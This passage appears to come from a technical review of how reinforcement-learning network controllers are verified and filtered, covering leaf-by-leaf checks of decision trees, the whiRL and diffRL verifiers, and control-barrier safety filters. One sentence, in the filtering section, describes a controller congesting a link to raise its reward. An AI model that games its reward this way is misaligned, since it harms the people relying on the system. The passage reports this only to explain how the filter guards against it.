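A simulation can reveal that a controller overloads a link, but it can't show that the controller never will, because nobody can simulate every state. A proof can cover all of them. Properties of decision trees are easy to prove because each leaf applies to the states where every input falls between a lower and an upper limit.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

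Suppose an operator requires that a tree never choose path A when A's utilisation exceeds 90%. Leaf *i* breaks this requirement only if it chooses A and its box contains such a state:

$$a_i=\text{A}\quad\text{and}\quad R_i\cap\{u_A>0.9\}\neq\varnothing$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the leaf's action, *R*ᵢ is its box and *u*_A is A's utilisation. A program can test a four-leaf tree as follows.

| Leaf | A's utilisation | Second condition | Choice | Can A be above 90%? | Result |
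|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 80% | Delay on A up to 30 ms | A | No | Passes |
| 2 | Up to 80% | Delay on A over 30 ms | B | No | Passes |
| 3 | Over 80% | B's utilisation up to 70% | B | Yes | Passes |
| 4 | Over 80% | B's utilisation over 70% | A | Yes | Fails |

With A at 95% and B at 75%, leaf 4 sends the flow to A. The leaf may still have matched the training data well if B was usually fuller when both paths were busy. An engineer can repair the leaf by adding a test that sends the flow to B when A is above 90%. The tree then meets the requirement in every state, including states absent from training. But it also chooses B when A is at 91% and B is at 99%, so the operator may want to reconsider the requirement.

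For each leaf that chooses A, the program only compares the upper limit on A's utilisation with 90%, so checking even a tree with 2,000 leaves takes a fraction of a second. An and colleagues found the faulty leaves in their heating controllers in much the same way.

ART's trees would fail a similar requirement at every leaf, because they do not test utilisation. ART relies on the controller to replace the tree in time, and a proof about a single tree cannot cover that replacement.

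Some requirements compare two states, such as "a small change in demand must not move more than 10% of the traffic". For these, the program checks pairs of leaves whose boxes touch or nearly touch. A tree with 200 leaves has 19,900 pairs in total, which are still easy to check. The earlier regression tree would fail this requirement because its traffic split jumps from 51% to 67% at one threshold.

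### Requirements that span several steps

The repaired tree never chooses path A when its utilisation is above 90%, but A's utilisation can still exceed 90%. Suppose new flows can add up to 15 percentage points to a path's utilisation between measurements. With A at 78%, leaf 1 may choose A, and its utilisation can reach 93% before the next measurement. To prove that A stays below 90%, the operator needs a network model that bounds how much traffic can arrive in one step and how quickly old flows finish.

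In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) introduced whiRL, a program that handles such requirements for neural controllers. The user describes the possible starting states *I*, the possible transitions *T* from one state to the next, and the bad states *B*. The program then looks for a run of *k* states that includes a bad one:

$$\exists\,x_1,\dots,x_k:\quad I(x_1)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1}T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=1}^{k}B(x_i)$$

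If no such run exists, the controller is safe for *k* states under that model. Other requirements are that something good eventually happens, such as a sender speeding up on an idle network. A controller can violate this kind of requirement only by repeating a loop of states forever in which the good thing never happens, so whiRL searches for such loops.

If the transition model *T* allows changes that the real network cannot make, any proof still holds, but a reported violation may be impossible in practice. A model that omits real changes is more dangerous. For example, if *T* does not include link failures, the proof does not apply when a link fails.

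Trees need the same kind of transition model. The search is also harder than checking each leaf separately, because the program may have to consider sequences of leaves. A 200-leaf tree has 320 billion sequences of five leaves, although the transition model would rule out most of them.

### Verifying the neural network directly

In 2019, *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, by Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, applied verification to video streaming, congestion control and resource management, but covered only the shortest possible runs and loops. whiRL later extended this work to longer runs and loops by joining *k* copies of the neural network into one large network and passing it to a solver.

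The solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so verification is feasible here mainly because the controllers are small. Eliyahu and colleagues list 48 neurons for Aurora and 384 for Pensieve.

| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | On an excellent network, eventually change the sending rate | No violation up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | On an excellent network, eventually raise the rate | Violated |
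| Aurora | Under heavy loss with low delay, cut the rate at once | Violated |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss with low delay, eventually cut the rate | No violation up to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | When downloads are fast, do not stream the whole video at the lowest bitrate | Violated |
| Pensieve | When downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty, eventually choose the lowest bitrate | No violation up to 8 steps |

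Aurora's failure on the second requirement is more surprising, because on an excellent network it could keep cutting its rate until it reached the minimum and then stay there. On the fourth requirement, the solver took seconds to check up to three steps and hours to check seven or eight, and it had no answer for nine after 24 hours.

Eliyahu and colleagues caution that they tested modified controllers. They replaced Aurora's activation functions with ones the solver could handle and retrained it, and they made Pensieve always take its most probable action. A deployed system may also have manual rules that override the neural network in cases where the solver finds a violation. They suggest using the violations to decide where such rules are necessary.

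whiRL's requirements describe narrow situations, such as delay within 1% of its minimum. Zangooei and colleagues instead check general rules over wide ranges of inputs. One of their rules for Pensieve is that a slightly higher measured throughput must not lower the bitrate by three levels or more. Their program, diffRL, runs two copies of the controller on slightly different inputs and asks a solver whether any forbidden pair of actions is possible. Pensieve has six such pairs for this rule.

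The solvers answered most of the Pensieve queries when each input could vary over the middle 60% to 80% of its range. Over the full range, many queries timed out after ten minutes. Shrinking the network from about 103,000 parameters to 27,000 cut the number of unanswered queries by about 45% and hardly changed the reward, so an operator who plans to verify a controller should train a small one.

The coverage figures overstate how much of the input space is covered, because they apply to each input separately. Aurora has nine inputs in this test, and the middle 70% of each makes up only 4% of all combinations. The excluded states are also the extreme ones. For a routing controller, the middle 70% of utilisation would stop at 85%, which excludes the states that worry an operator most. Aurora met all three of its requirements at 70% coverage and violated all three at full coverage.

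The violations can be severe. In a controller that divides radio capacity between services, changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one service's allocation from 3 to 29 of the 30 units. Ordinary testing could easily miss this. But Zangooei and colleagues point out that meeting these requirements does not make a controller good, since one that always takes the same action would meet them.

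These methods only partly apply to routing. The solver runs once for every forbidden pair of actions, which is impossible for CFR-RL's trillions of possible actions. The rules also require actions that have an order, as bitrates do, and paths have no such order. A controller that outputs a few split ratios would suit these methods better.

### Filtering each decision

A safety filter checks each decision before it reaches the network and corrects it if necessary, so nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. Dinh, Quang and Leguay (2024), in *Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions*, built one for a company's headquarters and three branches, with two paths between the headquarters and each branch. A control barrier function is a tool from robotics that keeps a machine within safe limits. Here it replaces the proposed split ratios *a*_θ with the closest ones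 that overload no link:

$$a^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a}\;\lVert a-a_\theta\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(a)\le 1$$

where μ is the maximum link utilisation.

If the controller proposes splitting 12 Gbps of traffic evenly between a 10 Gbps northern path and a 5 Gbps southern path, the southern path would run at 120% of capacity. The smallest correction that removes the overload moves 1 Gbps north, which leaves the northern path at 70% and the southern path at 100%. An operator would probably set the limit below 100%, since queues build up on a full link.

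The filter also prevents the controller from congesting a link to increase its reward. Dinh and colleagues explain that this can work when the reward depends only on average delay, because dropped traffic no longer counts towards the delay. Earlier systems added a penalty for overloads to the reward, which discourages them but doesn't rule them out.

In simulations, the filtered controllers achieved nearly optimal delay and respected link capacities during training and testing. *Safe Load Balancing in Software-Defined-Networking* (Dinh, Quang and Leguay, 2024) extended the work to general topologies and a simulator that models individual packets. The filtered controllers also outperformed methods without learning in this setting.

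The guarantee that Dinh and colleagues call "hard" has conditions. The filter looks for a safe split by random search, moving traffic from busier paths to emptier ones, and it could miss one that exists because the number of attempts is limited. A linear programme would always find a safe split if one exists, but avoiding slow solvers was a reason for using a neural network. If demand reaches 16 Gbps in the example, no safe split exists. The filter also relies on measured demand, which such controllers may collect only every five minutes, so a burst between measurements can still overload a link.

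The filter can enforce limits only on quantities it can calculate in advance. Utilisation follows from demand, capacity and the split ratios by simple arithmetic, but delay depends on queues and is much harder to predict. Verification, by contrast, takes hours before deployment but no time afterwards. It can also reveal unwanted behaviour that a check on single decisions would miss, such as Aurora's slide to its minimum rate.

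### Which controller the proof covers

A proof about an extracted decision tree guarantees how the computer network is controlled only if the tree is the deployed controller. If the neural network is still the deployed controller, the tree only approximates it, and the neural network can violate a requirement that the tree provably meets.

A property proven for a tree may not hold for the neural network, even when the tree's fidelity is high. If path A is above 90% in one state out of 1,000, a tree with 99.9% fidelity could choose B in all of those states, as the proof guarantees, while the neural network chooses A in all of them. Metis's tree for Pensieve has a fidelity of 84.3%, so it disagrees with its neural network much more often.

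Surveys do not always distinguish readable policies that control the network from those that only explain an opaque controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) instead classifies policies by how they were obtained, listing 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable surrogate for an opaque one. For verification, it makes no difference whether a tree was trained directly or learned from a teacher, as long as the tree is in control.

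A filter that often corrects the neural network creates another mismatch, because a decision tree distilled from the network alone describes decisions that never take effect. Engineers should record the corrected decisions and fit the tree to those.

### New traffic, failed links and new topologies

Meng and colleagues write that the generalisation ability of their interpretations "still needs investigation". They suggest deriving theoretical performance bounds or deploying the extracted controllers in production and measuring the results. Their evidence is limited. AuTO's tree handled medium-sized flows that were absent from its training, but on the same small network, and all their routing tests used NSFNet.

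In the hardest test of the load-balancing formulas so far, Singh and colleagues varied demand from about 0.3 to 1.3 times the combined capacity of the two links, a wide range, but never changed the links.

Ringer and Tokic report a distilled tree that scored 233 on a moon-landing task, compared with 149 for its teacher, and suggest that the simpler policy generalised better. That is possible, but a higher score on the same task is not evidence of how the tree would perform in unfamiliar conditions. On two harder tasks, simulated running and walking, the trees earned only 56% and 46% of their teachers' rewards.

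Network conditions are particularly likely to change from those a controller was trained for. Eliyahu and colleagues note that standard machine learning guarantees assume similar training and operating environments. They add that a change of routes or a new traffic source can break this assumption even for a controller trained on the network where it runs.

How well a tree handles changes in the network depends partly on its inputs. Suppose path A has a capacity of 10 Gbps and a tree sends new flows there until it carries 8 Gbps. If a fault halves the capacity, the tree will still assign up to 8 Gbps to a 5 Gbps path. A tree that tests for 80% utilisation would stop at 4 Gbps. An operator can find this problem before any failure by treating capacity as a variable in the proof, and engineers can avoid it by choosing inputs that scale with the network.

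A filter adapts more easily because it needs only the current paths and capacities. After a link fails, the same calculation applies to the remaining links. Retraining the neural network, however, invalidates any earlier proof about it.

### What people understand and trust

Researchers usually measure readability by counting a decision tree's leaves. Ringer and Tokic do too, but acknowledge that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one, and that only user studies can show which measures reflect human understanding. They also say that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, but the two works they cite are a position paper on classification models and an essay, which are weak support for a claim about controllers.

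There is even less evidence for claims about operators. Meng and colleagues write that operators "firmly hold a general fear" of using learned systems for critical tasks, and that Metis gives them a sense of confidence. Singh and colleagues write that operators are reluctant to use machine learning in production, and that people will trust a model if they understand it. Neither group measured fear, confidence or trust. Some of the formulas that Singh and colleagues extracted send more traffic to a link that is losing packets, and an operator who saw this might well trust the controller less.

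Researchers also disagree about what keeps operators from adopting these controllers. Meng and colleagues blame unreadable decisions, Eliyahu and colleagues blame the difficulty of showing that a controller is safe, and Dinh and colleagues blame unsafe exploration and decisions. Each group names the obstacle that its own method addresses, and none supports its claim with data from operators.

A useful study would give network engineers decision trees with 20, 200 and 2,000 leaves and ask them to predict the controller's actions and find a planted fault. It should include both sound and faulty controllers, because an explanation that increases trust in both would be harmful. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment trusted a model they should have rejected.

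There is also little evidence from real deployments that readable rules gain operators' trust. The most realistic use of extracted trees is Fuhrer and colleagues' test on network cards, but they used trees for speed, and the resulting policy was still hard to read.

### Whether operators need readable rules

The argument for requiring readable rules before deployment is that filters and proofs cover only the requirements somebody wrote down. An engineer reading one of ART's trees, for example, might spot the risk of packet reordering even if nobody had listed it. Readable rules also help engineers find out which decision caused an outage and what to change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) count explainability among the strict requirements of production mobile networks, alongside safety, robustness and low latency.

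The same survey calls for runtime monitoring and a way to roll back a bad policy, both of which work whether or not anyone can read the controller. Conventional traffic engineering suggests that readable rules are not strictly necessary. Operators use linear programmes that may output thousands of split ratios without any rule to explain them. They can read the programme's objective and constraints, and check that the solution satisfies the constraints. A filter imposes similar constraints on a neural network.

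For routing, the case for putting the filter first is stronger. Overloaded links are the main danger, and a filter can calculate them in advance. Its protection does not depend on how closely a tree matches the neural network or how carefully somebody reads the tree. A small tree could serve as the fallback, taking over if the filter cannot find a safe correction in time or if monitoring shows that performance has dropped. This tree needs only a few leaves, and the leaf-by-leaf proof applies to it because it is the controller that runs.
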